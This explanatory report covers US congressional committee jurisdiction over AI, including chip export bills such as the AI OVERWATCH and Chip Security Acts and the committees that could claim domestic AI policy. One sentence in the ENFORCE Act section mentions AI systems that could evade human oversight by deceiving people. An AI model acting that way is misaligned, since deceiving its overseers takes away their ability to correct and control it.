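# Committee jurisdiction and the fragmentation of AI oversight in the US Congress

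## What is committee jurisdiction, and why does it matter to a bill?

Committee jurisdiction is the set of subjects on which a congressional committee may consider bills and report them to its chamber. The House and the Senate each define it through their own rules and precedents. Almost every bill goes to a committee soon after a member introduces it, and most never leave it. The committee's chair therefore has a good deal of influence over whether a bill gets a hearing or a vote.

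Bills on selling AI chips abroad go mainly to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, while bills on developing and using AI in the US are spread across Commerce, Judiciary, Science and many other committees.

The chip bills concern export controls, which are rules that forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad or require a government licence to do so. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls on AI chips. One bill that House Foreign Affairs approved in January 2026 would have the department require a licence to export or re-export certain chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

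In the domestic bills, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, so a law that uses the term needs a test for which models it covers. One common test is a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training, often 10^26 operations, above which legal duties apply. This is convenient for people drafting laws because a developer can estimate the amount before training begins, but it only roughly measures what a model can do. Frontier licensing is a stronger measure than a duty to test or report, because a developer would need government permission before training or releasing a frontier model, much as a chip seller needs permission before shipping.

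### From introduction to the floor

Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), an overview by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes what happens next. The bill receives a number and goes to one or more committees, a step known as referral. The committee may hold a hearing, where government agencies, companies and other witnesses give their views, but a bill can advance without one. The key step is the markup, a meeting where members debate, amend and vote on the text. If a majority votes to report the bill, it moves to a calendar, a list of bills the full chamber may take up. Many bills on the calendar never reach the floor, and a bill that has not become law when the two-year Congress ends must start again in the next one.

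Floor time is a second hurdle. In the House, leaders of the majority party largely decide which bills come up. They can bring one up quickly under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. Representative Lawler used this procedure on January 12, 2026, for a bill to control remote access to items covered by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). In the Senate, a bare majority cannot force a vote on most bills. Unless every senator agrees to proceed, supporters usually need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate.

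A bill first has to get past the committee chair. Each committee receives far more bills than it could examine, and the chair, who always belongs to the majority party, picks which ones get a hearing or a markup. The chair normally also picks the text that the committee will mark up, which may be a new draft instead of the bill as introduced. A chair who dislikes a bill can stop it by leaving it off the agenda, without having to argue against it or risk a vote on it.

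Committee members can try to force a meeting on a bill if the chair won't schedule one. Under the procedures described in the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), three or more members of a House committee can file a written request for a meeting on a particular bill. The chair then has three calendar days to schedule the meeting, which must take place within seven calendar days of the request. If the chair does nothing, a majority of the committee can call the meeting without the chair's consent. Getting that majority is hard because the majority party almost always holds most of the seats, so some members of the chair's own party would have to oppose the chair publicly. House members can also remove a bill from committee with a discharge petition, which requires signatures from a majority of the whole House.

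A committee chair who supports a bill can move it quickly. House rules require only that a markup begin no sooner than the third day after notice, and that the text be public 24 hours ahead. Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs chair, introduced his own chip bill, the AI Overwatch Act, in December 2025, as reported in Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). His committee approved it on January 21 by 42 votes to 2, despite opposition from within the White House. Committees rarely mark up bills they expect to reject, so a lopsided vote like this one partly reflects the chair's choice of which bills to bring up.

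### How the House refers a bill

The House has 20 standing committees, and clause 1 of House Rule X lists the subjects that belong to each. Rule XII requires the Speaker to refer a bill so that every committee with jurisdiction over any provision can consider that provision "to the maximum extent feasible". A single section can therefore bring in another committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* explains that, in practice, the House Parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes the daily decisions on the Speaker's behalf and hears arguments from members when a case is unclear.

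Most bills still fall to one committee. When Representative Huizenga introduced the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which would have the Secretary of Commerce issue standards for security mechanisms on chips, it went to Foreign Affairs alone. If a bill goes to several committees, the Speaker must name one of them the primary committee, the one responsible for its main subject. The others can come in by different means:

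- An additional referral sends the bill to another committee at the same time as the primary one, when a member introduces it.
- A sequential referral sends it to a further committee, under a time limit, after another has reported it.
- A split referral divides the text and gives different parts to different committees. The House rarely does this now.

A bill to cut members' pay when government funding lapses shows how the House usually refers a bill to more than one committee. The Congressional Record lists House Administration first, as the primary committee, and then Oversight and Government Reform, as an additional one. The Speaker is to decide later how long each may keep the bill. Each committee receives the whole bill but may act only on the provisions within its own jurisdiction.

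The primary committee has more power over the bill than the others on such a list. Speakers rarely set a deadline for it, and the House generally defers to its judgment on whether to report the bill. Once it has reported, the Speaker usually gives the remaining committees a deadline, and a committee that misses it loses the bill. The Speaker can make this period very short. House Practice's *Introduction and Reference of Bills*, a guide to House procedure from the 1990s, gives examples of a single day. On November 12, 2025, the Energy and Commerce Committee reported a bill to require access to AM radio in motor vehicles. The Congressional Record (2025) for that day shows the Homeland Security and Transportation committees giving up the bill immediately afterwards, which cleared it for the House calendar. The primary chair can therefore usually stop a bill by doing nothing. The other chairs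 can slow it down or bargain over their sections, but they cannot hold it for long against a Speaker who wants it on the floor.

Until 1975 a House bill could go to only one committee, however many subjects it covered. Speaker Tip O'Neill began naming a primary committee for bills sent to more than one in 1983, and the House made the practice mandatory in 1995. Since 2003 the Speaker has been able to name more than one primary committee in "extraordinary circumstances". By March 2020 Speakers had done so three times, always for legislation on Medicare's prescription drug benefit.

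### How the Senate differs

The Senate's Rule XXV also lists subjects by committee, but the Senate normally sends a bill to only one committee. Under Rule XVII of the *Standing Rules of the Senate*, the presiding officer settles any dispute in favour of the committee with jurisdiction over the subject that "predominates" in the bill. Senators can appeal against the decision. As in the House, a nonpartisan parliamentarian handles the ordinary cases.

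A Senate bill goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its predominant subject, which is usually the one that takes up the most text. *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* (Oleszek 2021) gives the example of forests. The Agriculture Committee has jurisdiction over forestry in general, and the Energy and Natural Resources Committee has jurisdiction over forests on public land. A bill mainly about private and state forests goes to Agriculture even if some of its provisions apply to federal forests. The exception is a bill that raises revenue, which goes to the Finance Committee no matter how little of its text is about taxes.

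Suppose a bill devoted forty pages to the duties of AI developers and five to chip exports. In the House, the five pages on exports could be enough for the bill to be referred to Foreign Affairs as well. In the Senate, the whole bill would go to the committee responsible for its main subject, the duties of AI developers, and the Banking Committee would have no formal part in it. One Senate chair would control the whole text, including the export provisions, on which Banking has the expertise. The Senate therefore divides control of AI legislation more between bills than within them, since two AI bills with different emphases can go to different chairs.

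The Senate can refer a bill to more than one committee, but this ordinarily requires unanimous consent, usually after the committees have negotiated terms. In 1988, for example, senators agreed that certain National Science Foundation bills would go first to what is now the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee and then to Commerce. Since 1977 the majority and minority leaders have also been able to propose a shared referral by joint motion, but Mark Oleszek found no case of their doing so. Rule XIV lets senators avoid referral altogether, because an objection at the right moment puts a bill straight on the calendar. Such a bill will probably still need the relevant committee's support to get any attention on the floor.

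### Why claims overlap, and how committees settle them

Much of House Rule X dates from the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946, which merged 44 House committees into 19. The drafters took most of its wording from older precedents. Later Houses revised it, most heavily in 1995 and again when they created a homeland security committee, but they left gaps and overlaps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral* (2014). Some entries seem outdated. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Rules of the House of Representatives* still gives the Agriculture Committee jurisdiction over "entomology and plant quarantine" and home economics.

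The larger difficulty is that the entries name broad subjects, and most government activities involve several of them. Road construction belongs to the Transportation Committee, but the annual spending on it belongs to Appropriations, the fuel taxes that help pay for it to Ways and Means, and car safety to Energy and Commerce. Trade is also split among committees. Walter Oleszek (2007) points out in *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* that Energy and Commerce has "foreign commerce generally", Foreign Affairs has "international economic policy", and Ways and Means has "reciprocal trade agreements". The right committee is still clear for most bills, but it is harder to identify for new subjects, which nobody had in mind when the rules were written.

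House referrals depend heavily on precedent. Once a committee has received a bill on a subject, it tends to receive similar bills. Even a mistaken referral of a public bill gives the committee jurisdiction over that bill if nobody corrects the mistake. When a bill becomes law, the House presumes that later amendments to that law belong to the committee that produced it, so a committee that succeeds early can keep a subject for decades. Less formally, the Parliamentarian may also consider which committee the sponsor sits on and what the sponsor is known for, especially if the sponsor is a chair, and members often draft bills with a particular committee in mind. Precedent is a weaker guide in the Senate, where a long bill on many subjects goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its largest part. The referral reveals little about which committees have jurisdiction over the smaller parts.

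Committees guard these claims but often agree not to use them, usually through an exchange of letters. When the primary committee has reported a bill and the leadership wants to schedule it, a second committee may still have a claim on part of the text. The second committee's chair writes to the primary committee's chair and offers to forgo formal consideration, on the understanding that this does not weaken the second committee's jurisdiction over the same subject in future. The second chair commonly also requests seats for the committee's members on any conference committee, the temporary panel that reconciles House and Senate versions of a bill. The primary committee's chair writes back to agree, and the letters usually appear in the Congressional Record.

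The 2026 farm bill prompted letters between committees about jurisdiction. In the Congressional Record's *Extensions of Remarks* (2026), Glenn Thompson, the Agriculture chair, acknowledges that the Financial Services Committee will not take up the bill and that it waives no jurisdiction by not acting. He also supports its request for conference seats. The Small Business Committee wrote to him in March to confirm an understanding on the same bill. The seats matter because a committee can later cite its members' presence at a conference as evidence that it has a claim on the subject.

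When the same dispute keeps recurring, two committee chairs may sign a memorandum that sets a standing boundary. The chairs of the House committees on Homeland Security and on Transportation did this in 2007 for bills on emergency preparedness, with terrorism as the dividing line. Letters and memoranda do not always work, and Walter Oleszek accepts that fights over jurisdiction can stall legislation. But he describes cooperation as the norm, traces some disputes to rivalry between chairs rather than to the rules, and argues that moderate competition improves a bill by bringing more expertise to it. A count of overlapping claims is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that overlap stopped a bill.

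### Legislating and investigating

The legislative jurisdiction described so far is the authority to receive bills and report them. Committees also have oversight jurisdiction, which lets them hold hearings and investigate how agencies carry out the law. Its boundaries are looser. House rules give several committees "special oversight" of programmes whose legislation belongs to another panel, and the Oversight and Government Reform Committee can look into almost any part of the government. Committees sometimes quarrel over who should run an inquiry, but less often than over bills, perhaps because one committee's hearing does not prevent another from holding its own. Oversight also involves no referral to dispute, and a member generally cannot settle which committee should lead by raising a procedural objection on the floor.

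Standing committees are permanent and can both report bills and conduct oversight. The House has 20, and the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2025) counts 16 in the Senate. A chamber creates a select committee for a particular purpose, often to handle a subject that spans several standing committees, and decides its powers case by case. Of the two select committees in the House, the intelligence committee operates much like a standing committee, while the committee on competition with China can investigate and make recommendations but cannot report bills. Senate select committees may be given the power to report legislation, according to the U.S. Senate's *Frequently Asked Questions About Committees*, but most are not.

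Joint committees draw members from both chambers. The four permanent ones carry out studies or housekeeping, such as supervising government printing, and do not consider bills. The 2011–2012 Congress made an exception when it set up a temporary joint committee on reducing the deficit and gave it the power to consider legislative proposals.

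## Which committees handle chip exports, and how far have their bills got?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved several chip export bills since 2024 with support from both parties. The Senate Banking Committee had not marked up any of the bills now before Congress by June 2026, and there is no sign that it has since. Even so, three of them are close to becoming law, because negotiators agreed in early December to put them in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill.

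### Why the chambers use different committees

Clause 1(i) of House Rule X gives the Foreign Affairs Committee jurisdiction over "Export controls, including nonproliferation of nuclear technology and nuclear hardware". In the Senate, Rule XXV gives the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs both "Export and foreign trade promotion" and "Export controls". The Senate's list of the Foreign Relations Committee's responsibilities includes nuclear transfer policy and the protection of American business interests abroad, but not export controls.

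The House banking committee also once handled export controls. According to the notes printed with the House rules, this changed with the Committee Reform Amendments of 1974, which took effect on January 3, 1975, and moved subjects among many committees. Foreign Affairs gained export controls and international economic policy from the Banking and Currency Committee, now called Financial Services, and gave it international finance and international monetary organisations. The Senate never made a matching transfer.

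The Senate's assignment of export controls to a banking committee has a historical basis. After the Second World War, the government used the controls both to deny strategic goods to the Soviet bloc and to keep scarce goods at home and hold down prices. The Senate rule still lists them with price controls, economic stabilisation and defence production. Their main purpose has since become national security, which the House assignment fits better.

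*Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) counts four comprehensive laws that Congress has passed since 1949 on exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The latest, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, gives BIS its authority over AI chips. The previous law had expired, and presidents had kept the controls going under emergency powers. Congress passed the 2018 Act as part of that year's NDAA, without changing how the committees divide jurisdiction. When Senate Banking chair Tim Scott asked Nvidia's chief executive to testify in November 2026, he cited both the Senate's rules and the 2018 Act as the basis for his committee's jurisdiction, according to *US Senate Banking Committee seeks Lutnick, Jensen’s testimony* (The Tribune, 2026).

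As a result, the Senate's foreign policy committee has no formal part in chip legislation. A May 2026 guide for congressional staff by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risks, describes Senate Foreign Relations as having much the same remit as House Foreign Affairs, but without jurisdiction over BIS.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee keeps export licensing bills with the full committee, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *About The Committee*, so its chair controls them directly. The Senate Banking Committee has assigned export controls to a subcommittee on national security and international trade and finance, though the chair of the full committee still decides what the full committee marks up.

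### What the China select committee can do

The House created its Select Committee on the Strategic Competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party in January 2023. It can investigate and make recommendations but cannot report bills, so its ideas reach the floor through other committees. In December 2023 it published about 150 recommendations for changing economic relations with China. Bills based on its export control recommendations go to the Foreign Affairs Committee.

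The ENFORCE Act of 2024 took this route. Its sponsors included John Moolenaar, the select committee's chair; Raja Krishnamoorthi, then its ranking member (the senior member from the minority party); Michael McCaul, who then chaired Foreign Affairs; and Susan Wild, a Democrat. McCaul had the power to schedule a markup, which Moolenaar lacked, and the bill cleared Foreign Affairs with overwhelming bipartisan support, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *House Foreign Affairs Committee advances bill to facilitate export curbs*.

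The select committee may be closed when the majority changes. After the November elections, Semafor reported that Democrats on Foreign Affairs were urging party leaders to close it, arguing that other committees were better placed to do its work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker in January, said he would discuss this with the incoming committee leaders.

### The main bills

| Bill | What it would control | Furthest stage by December 4, 2026 |
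|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act | Exports of AI models | Approved by House Foreign Affairs in 2024; lapsed when that Congress ended |
| GAIN AI Act | Chip exports while American buyers are waiting | Passed by the Senate in its fiscal 2026 NDAA; dropped from the final version |
| Remote Access Security Act | Use of controlled chips through the cloud | Passed by the House |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) | Licences to sell advanced chips to China and some other countries | Approved by House Foreign Affairs, 42 to 2; accepted by negotiators for the fiscal 2027 NDAA |
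| Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) | Diversion and smuggling of chips | Accepted by negotiators for the fiscal 2027 NDAA |
| MATCH Act (S. 4281 and H.R. 8170) | Machines for making chips | Accepted by negotiators for the fiscal 2027 NDAA |

The ENFORCE Act is the only bill in the table that covers AI models rather than hardware. It would have let the president require a licence to export AI systems that pose national security risks. The Future of Life Institute's examples include systems that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks, or evade human oversight by deceiving people. Committees that handle domestic AI policy worry about the same capabilities. Foreign Affairs could take up the bill because the licences were for exports, whereas a bill requiring a developer to get a licence before releasing the same model at home would have gone to another committee.

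Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act as a separate bill in November 2025. It would stop chipmakers from exporting advanced chips to countries under a US arms embargo while American demand was unmet. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *JUST IN* (2026) calls this a "right of first refusal" for American companies. This restriction is weaker than a ban, since exports could resume once American demand was met.

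The Remote Access Security Act addresses a gap in export controls, which traditionally apply when a physical item crosses a border. A Chinese company can rent computing time on chips in Malaysia or Virginia without importing anything. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) explains that the bill would let the Commerce Department license remote access if it found that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The department has since closed part of the gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Some shipments to overseas data centres now need a licence if the centre supplies significant computing power to companies based in China, and an operator may also need one to start serving such companies with chips it already has.

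That rule makes the bill less urgent, but the executive branch can withdraw a rule much more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The Trump administration has already undone a restriction on remote access that the Biden administration imposed in its final days, according to *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee from a former national security official now at the Hudson Institute think tank.

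The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. It would have the Commerce Department require chips sent abroad to carry a mechanism that tracks their location or monitors inventory, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Feith cites an estimate that, through 2025, smugglers brought into China computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total.

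Nvidia and other companies had objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But on November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the US to use software that can track its processors for government audits. This makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible, although Nvidia could still object to the mechanism the department chose.

The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. Feith considers these machines possibly the most important part of export control, because they would let China produce its own chips later, while a finished chip gives it computing power today. The US cannot cut off the supply alone because the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron also sell the equipment. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year.

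The bill would start with a period of negotiation with allied governments. The administration would then apply American controls to equipment made abroad, using its existing powers over foreign products that depend on American technology. An earlier text would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing certain machines already in China. The version in the defence talks would allow this with US permission, Eastland reports.

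The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved several bipartisan export control bills on April 22, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported that the White House and industry had already raised concerns about new limits on chipmaking tools. When Feith testified in June, the package before the Senate had grown to include two bills only loosely related to chip exports. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would identify foreign actors who copy an American model by querying it many times and training another model on the answers. The Chip EQUIP Act would keep equipment from certain foreign suppliers out of American chip factories that receive public money.

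Feith argues for passing the bills together because each one blocks a way round the others. If the US only bans sales, Chinese companies can still rent chips, buy smuggled ones or try to make their own. This is a reasonable argument for a package, but Feith advocates tighter controls, and the argument does not settle whether they are worthwhile. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, took the opposite view. In Khawam's summary, Sacks believed that selling chips to China keeps Chinese AI dependent on American technology, while refusing to sell speeds up China's own industry. Feith replies that China has built up high-speed rail, solar power and batteries without comparable American controls to push it.

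### How the AI OVERWATCH Act would work

The AI OVERWATCH Act grew out of a policy change in December 2025, when the administration said it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China. The next month, a BIS rule replaced the presumption of denial for such licences with case-by-case review. The rule capped shipments of each chip at half its US sales, which Khawam says would still let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. Licensing records that Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs chair, released in November 2026 support this estimate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, though none had shipped by then.

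Mast's bill, in the version that Foreign Affairs approved in January, would divide advanced chips into two groups. Chips such as the H200 would go through congressional review:

1. A company would apply to the Commerce Department for a licence, as it does now.
2. Before approving a sale to a "country of concern", the department would notify House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking at least 30 days ahead, or 60 days during the summer recess. These countries include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.
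3. During that time Congress could pass a joint resolution blocking the licence. Both chambers would have to pass it, and the president could veto it.
4. If Congress did not block it, the department could issue the licence.

The department would have to deny every licence for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, with no waiver. The same ban would cover some weaker chips first marketed after January 1, 2026. This is meant to stop chipmakers from designing new products to fall just under the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20, an earlier chip for China.

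The bill would also have cancelled existing licences for these sales and frozen new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI. Its technical limits would have stayed fixed for at least 24 months after that. It would have let approved American cloud companies install chips in friendly countries without some of the licences they now need, as long as they kept ownership and control.

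The 30-day review copies the Arms Export Control Act, which has applied to major weapons sales since 1976. That law's record suggests the formal vote would rarely matter. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales, and none has succeeded, because a president who wants a sale can veto the resolution. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The incoming Democratic majorities, which Lau and colleagues count as at least 259 representatives and 56 senators, would need a good number of Republican votes.

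Committees do have real influence over arms sales, but they exercise it before the formal notice. The State Department tells them about a planned sale informally, typically 20 to 40 days ahead. If the chair or ranking member of a committee with jurisdiction places a "hold", the department generally delays the notice while they negotiate. Khawam regards this stage as more important than the statutory one. It developed as a State Department practice, however, and Commerce would have to adopt something similar for chip licences. House Foreign Affairs already reviews arms sales, but in the Senate the Banking Committee would review chip licences, while Foreign Relations has the fifty years of experience with the arms sales procedure.

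Opponents said the bill intruded on the president's authority over foreign policy. Sacks shared a social media post calling the bill an assault on presidential power, with the comment "Correct." Khawam finds the constitutional objection weak, because the Constitution gives Congress power to regulate foreign commerce and the president's control over exports comes from laws that Congress passed. Congress has overruled the executive on technology exports before. In the NDAA for fiscal 1999, it reclassified commercial satellites as defence items and moved control of their export from Commerce to the State Department.

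Shortly before the January markup, about a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar attacks on the bill within two days, and two of them made the same typing error. Nobody has established who organised the posts. They had little visible effect on the committee, where only two members voted against the bill.

The White House has since revised the text to add provisions on Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues describe the November draft as permanently banning sales of the most advanced chips to China, while Eastland writes that the bill aims to block sales of Blackwell-level chips for at least 18 months. Both could be right if the ban is permanent but the chip definition is fixed for only 18 months, much as the January text fixed its limits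 for 24. Negotiators had not released the final wording by December 4.

### Why the bills stopped at Senate Banking

By the summer of 2026 Foreign Affairs had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act and the April slate, and the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act. Senate Banking had held hearings. On June 11 Feith told its members he looked forward to discussing the bills "as you consider whether to mark them up", which implies the committee had not yet marked them up. The Future of Life Institute's guide from May lists Senate Banking's main action on AI as a bill about regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try products under relaxed rules.

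Chip controls had supporters on the committee. Banks, a member, and Elizabeth Warren, its ranking Democrat, sponsored the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act together. In July Warren used a statutory power to demand information from the administration about how it enforced chip controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). But Scott set the committee's agenda, and he first signalled support for the chip bills on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

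Jurisdiction explains how Scott could hold the bills for so long, but not why he chose to. The administration had opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, and a Republican chair has reasons to avoid a public fight with a Republican president. Mast accepted that fight, which suggests that who chairs a committee matters as well as which committee it is. At an event with Banks in June, Mast explained the delay differently, calling Congress an "old dog" that dislikes new tricks and saying that too few members understood AI well enough to see the threat. That might explain slow progress in general, but not why one committee voted 42 to 2 while the other did not vote.

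### Going round a committee with the defence bill

If a committee will not mark up a bill, its supporters can also try to attach it to the NDAA. The House and Senate Armed Services committees write the NDAA each year, and Eastland notes that Congress has passed it every year for the last half century. Members try to add other measures to it because they treat it as a bill that has to pass. They can do this during the Armed Services markup, in a floor amendment, or when the House and Senate negotiate a combined version. Banks and Warren sit on Armed Services as well as Banking, so they could take part in the markup themselves.

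Attaching a chip bill to the NDAA also makes it harder to veto than it would be on its own. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump would have to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it, because he wants higher defence spending and money for the war with Iran.

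Sponsors still need the consent of the Armed Services committees' leaders and the party leaders in each chamber. The negotiators also usually ask the committees with jurisdiction over an outside measure whether they object, though this seems to be a custom rather than a requirement of either chamber's rules. The House Financial Services chair used it to keep limits on American investment in Chinese technology out of the fiscal 2024 bill. A chair may therefore be able to block a measure even when its sponsor avoids the committee's markup. The chair's position is still weaker than in committee, where a chair can stop a bill by not acting on it. Here the chair has to object, and takes the blame for removing a measure that everyone else involved has accepted.

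The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of its version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, but the final bill left it out after Nvidia led a lobbying effort against it with White House backing. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Negotiators settle the final NDAA in private and near a deadline, so a company or the White House needs to persuade only a few people to remove a provision, and no member has to vote against it in public.

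The Senate tried to begin debate on the fiscal 2027 defense policy bill on July 14, but the vote was 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed. Democrats opposed starting debate, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited the president's military actions involving Iran and the bill's overall cost. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 219 to 206, largely along party lines, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version rather than one the full Senate had passed.

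Reports differ on whether the Senate text already included the chip bills. On November 11, The Korea Times wrote that it contained the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts. On November 23, Kasanmascheff described a ban on exporting some of the most powerful chips as only a proposed Senate amendment, and said the House-passed bill had nothing comparable. Since the chip provisions were not in the House bill, they had to survive the negotiations, which the GAIN AI Act had failed to do a year earlier.

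By then, Jeffries had said he would work to keep the chip provisions, and Speaker Mike Johnson also supported adding restrictions. The administration, which had helped to remove the GAIN AI Act, had this time contributed language to the AI OVERWATCH Act and technical comments on the MATCH Act, without endorsing either.

Scott gave his approval on December 3, shortly before he opened a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that he was the last lawmaker whose agreement the negotiators needed, and that the three bills had been included with minimal changes. They did not name the BLADE Act (S. 5252) among the included measures, though its provisions had also circulated in November as possible additions.

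As of December 4, the negotiators expected to release the text within days, and both chambers still had to pass it before it could go to the president. If they do not pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, the three bills will have to start again in the same two committees. Democrats would then control both committees, and Warren, who supports all three bills, would be in line to chair Banking.

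## Which committees can claim domestic AI, and on what grounds?

No House or Senate rule assigns artificial intelligence to a committee, and neither chamber's list of committee subjects includes the term. The closest entry on the House list is cybersecurity, which the House added to the Homeland Security Committee's subjects in 2023, but only for the work of the Department of Homeland Security. The closest on the Senate list is "Science, engineering, and technology research and development and policy", which belongs to the Commerce Committee.

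A committee that wants an AI bill therefore has to connect it to an older subject. This is usually easy because the subjects are broad and AI has many uses. Selling a model across state lines is interstate commerce, a model that copies novels raises a copyright question, and using a model to screen job applicants raises a labour question.

Committees also base their claims to AI on the agencies they oversee. House rules mostly list subjects rather than agencies, as the Congressional Research Service points out, but they do name a few, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the part of the Commerce Department that contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. The rules do not name the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The Energy and Commerce Committee oversees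 the FTC through the committee's jurisdiction over consumer protection.

### The main claims

The table shows each main committee's strongest grounds for claiming domestic AI. The wording comes from the House's published text of Rule X and from Senate Rule XXV in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*. Most of the agencies come from the Future of Life Institute's guide for congressional staff.

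| Committee | Grounds in the rules | Main agency for AI | AI matters it could take up |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | "Interstate and foreign commerce generally"; consumer protection | FTC | Duties on companies that build or sell AI |
| House Science, Space, and Technology | NIST; scientific research; nonmilitary energy laboratories | CAISI, through NIST | Model testing, technical standards, research |
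| House Judiciary | "Criminal law enforcement and criminalization"; copyright; monopolies | Justice Department | Crimes, training data, competition |
| House Oversight and Government Reform | Government operations, "including Federal procurement"; federal relations with the states | No single agency | The government's own use of AI |
| House Homeland Security | Cybersecurity functions of the Department of Homeland Security | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | AI-assisted attacks on networks |
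| House Education and Workforce | "Education or labor generally" | Labor Department | AI in workplaces and schools |
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | "Interstate commerce"; technology policy; "Standards and measurement" | FTC and CAISI | Duties on companies, model testing, research |
| Senate Judiciary | "Judicial proceedings, civil and criminal, generally"; copyright; monopolies | Justice Department | Crimes, lawsuits, training data |
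| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Organisation of the executive branch; civil service | Department of Homeland Security, including CISA | The government's own use of AI, new agencies, cybersecurity |
| Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) | "Measures relating to education, labor, health, and public welfare" | Labor Department | AI in workplaces, schools and medicine |
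| Senate Energy and Natural Resources | "Energy research and development" | Energy Department's laboratories | Testing and computing at the laboratories |

Other committees have narrower claims. The House Administration Committee has jurisdiction over federal elections, so it could receive a bill on AI-generated campaign videos. A bill on AI in bank lending could go to Financial Services, and one on autonomous weapons to Armed Services.

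The chambers differ mainly in that Senate Commerce covers both the regulation of companies and the testing of models, while the House divides these between two committees. The House commerce committee once had both as well. In July 1958 the House set up a Committee on Science and Astronautics and gave it the Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST. CAISI falls under the Science Committee today because of that transfer, which the House made while it was organising itself to oversee space flight.

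The two chambers would divide work on one of the main Democratic proposals differently. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair Senate Commerce, wants enforceable safety standards developed by NIST, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Her committee could write the whole scheme, including a role for the FTC in enforcing it. In the House, the Science Committee would have a claim to NIST's part, and Energy and Commerce would have a claim to companies' duties under the standards.

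Energy and Commerce still has the strongest general claim in the House. Both the Future of Life Institute and the committee itself describe its jurisdiction as the broadest of any authorising committee (one that writes the laws for programmes and agencies rather than setting their annual funding). Its health jurisdiction gave it grounds for a December 2025 hearing on AI and biological threats, which the committee describes in *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025). In September 2026 another of its subcommittees considered bills on drinking water systems, partly because data centres need so much water.

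Committees decide how to divide work among their own subcommittees, and some use this to advertise an interest in AI. House Judiciary has a Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2025) assigned "technology generally" to one of its subcommittees without mentioning AI. The Speaker refers bills under the rules of the House, which neither choice changes, so a subcommittee's name is weak evidence of jurisdiction.

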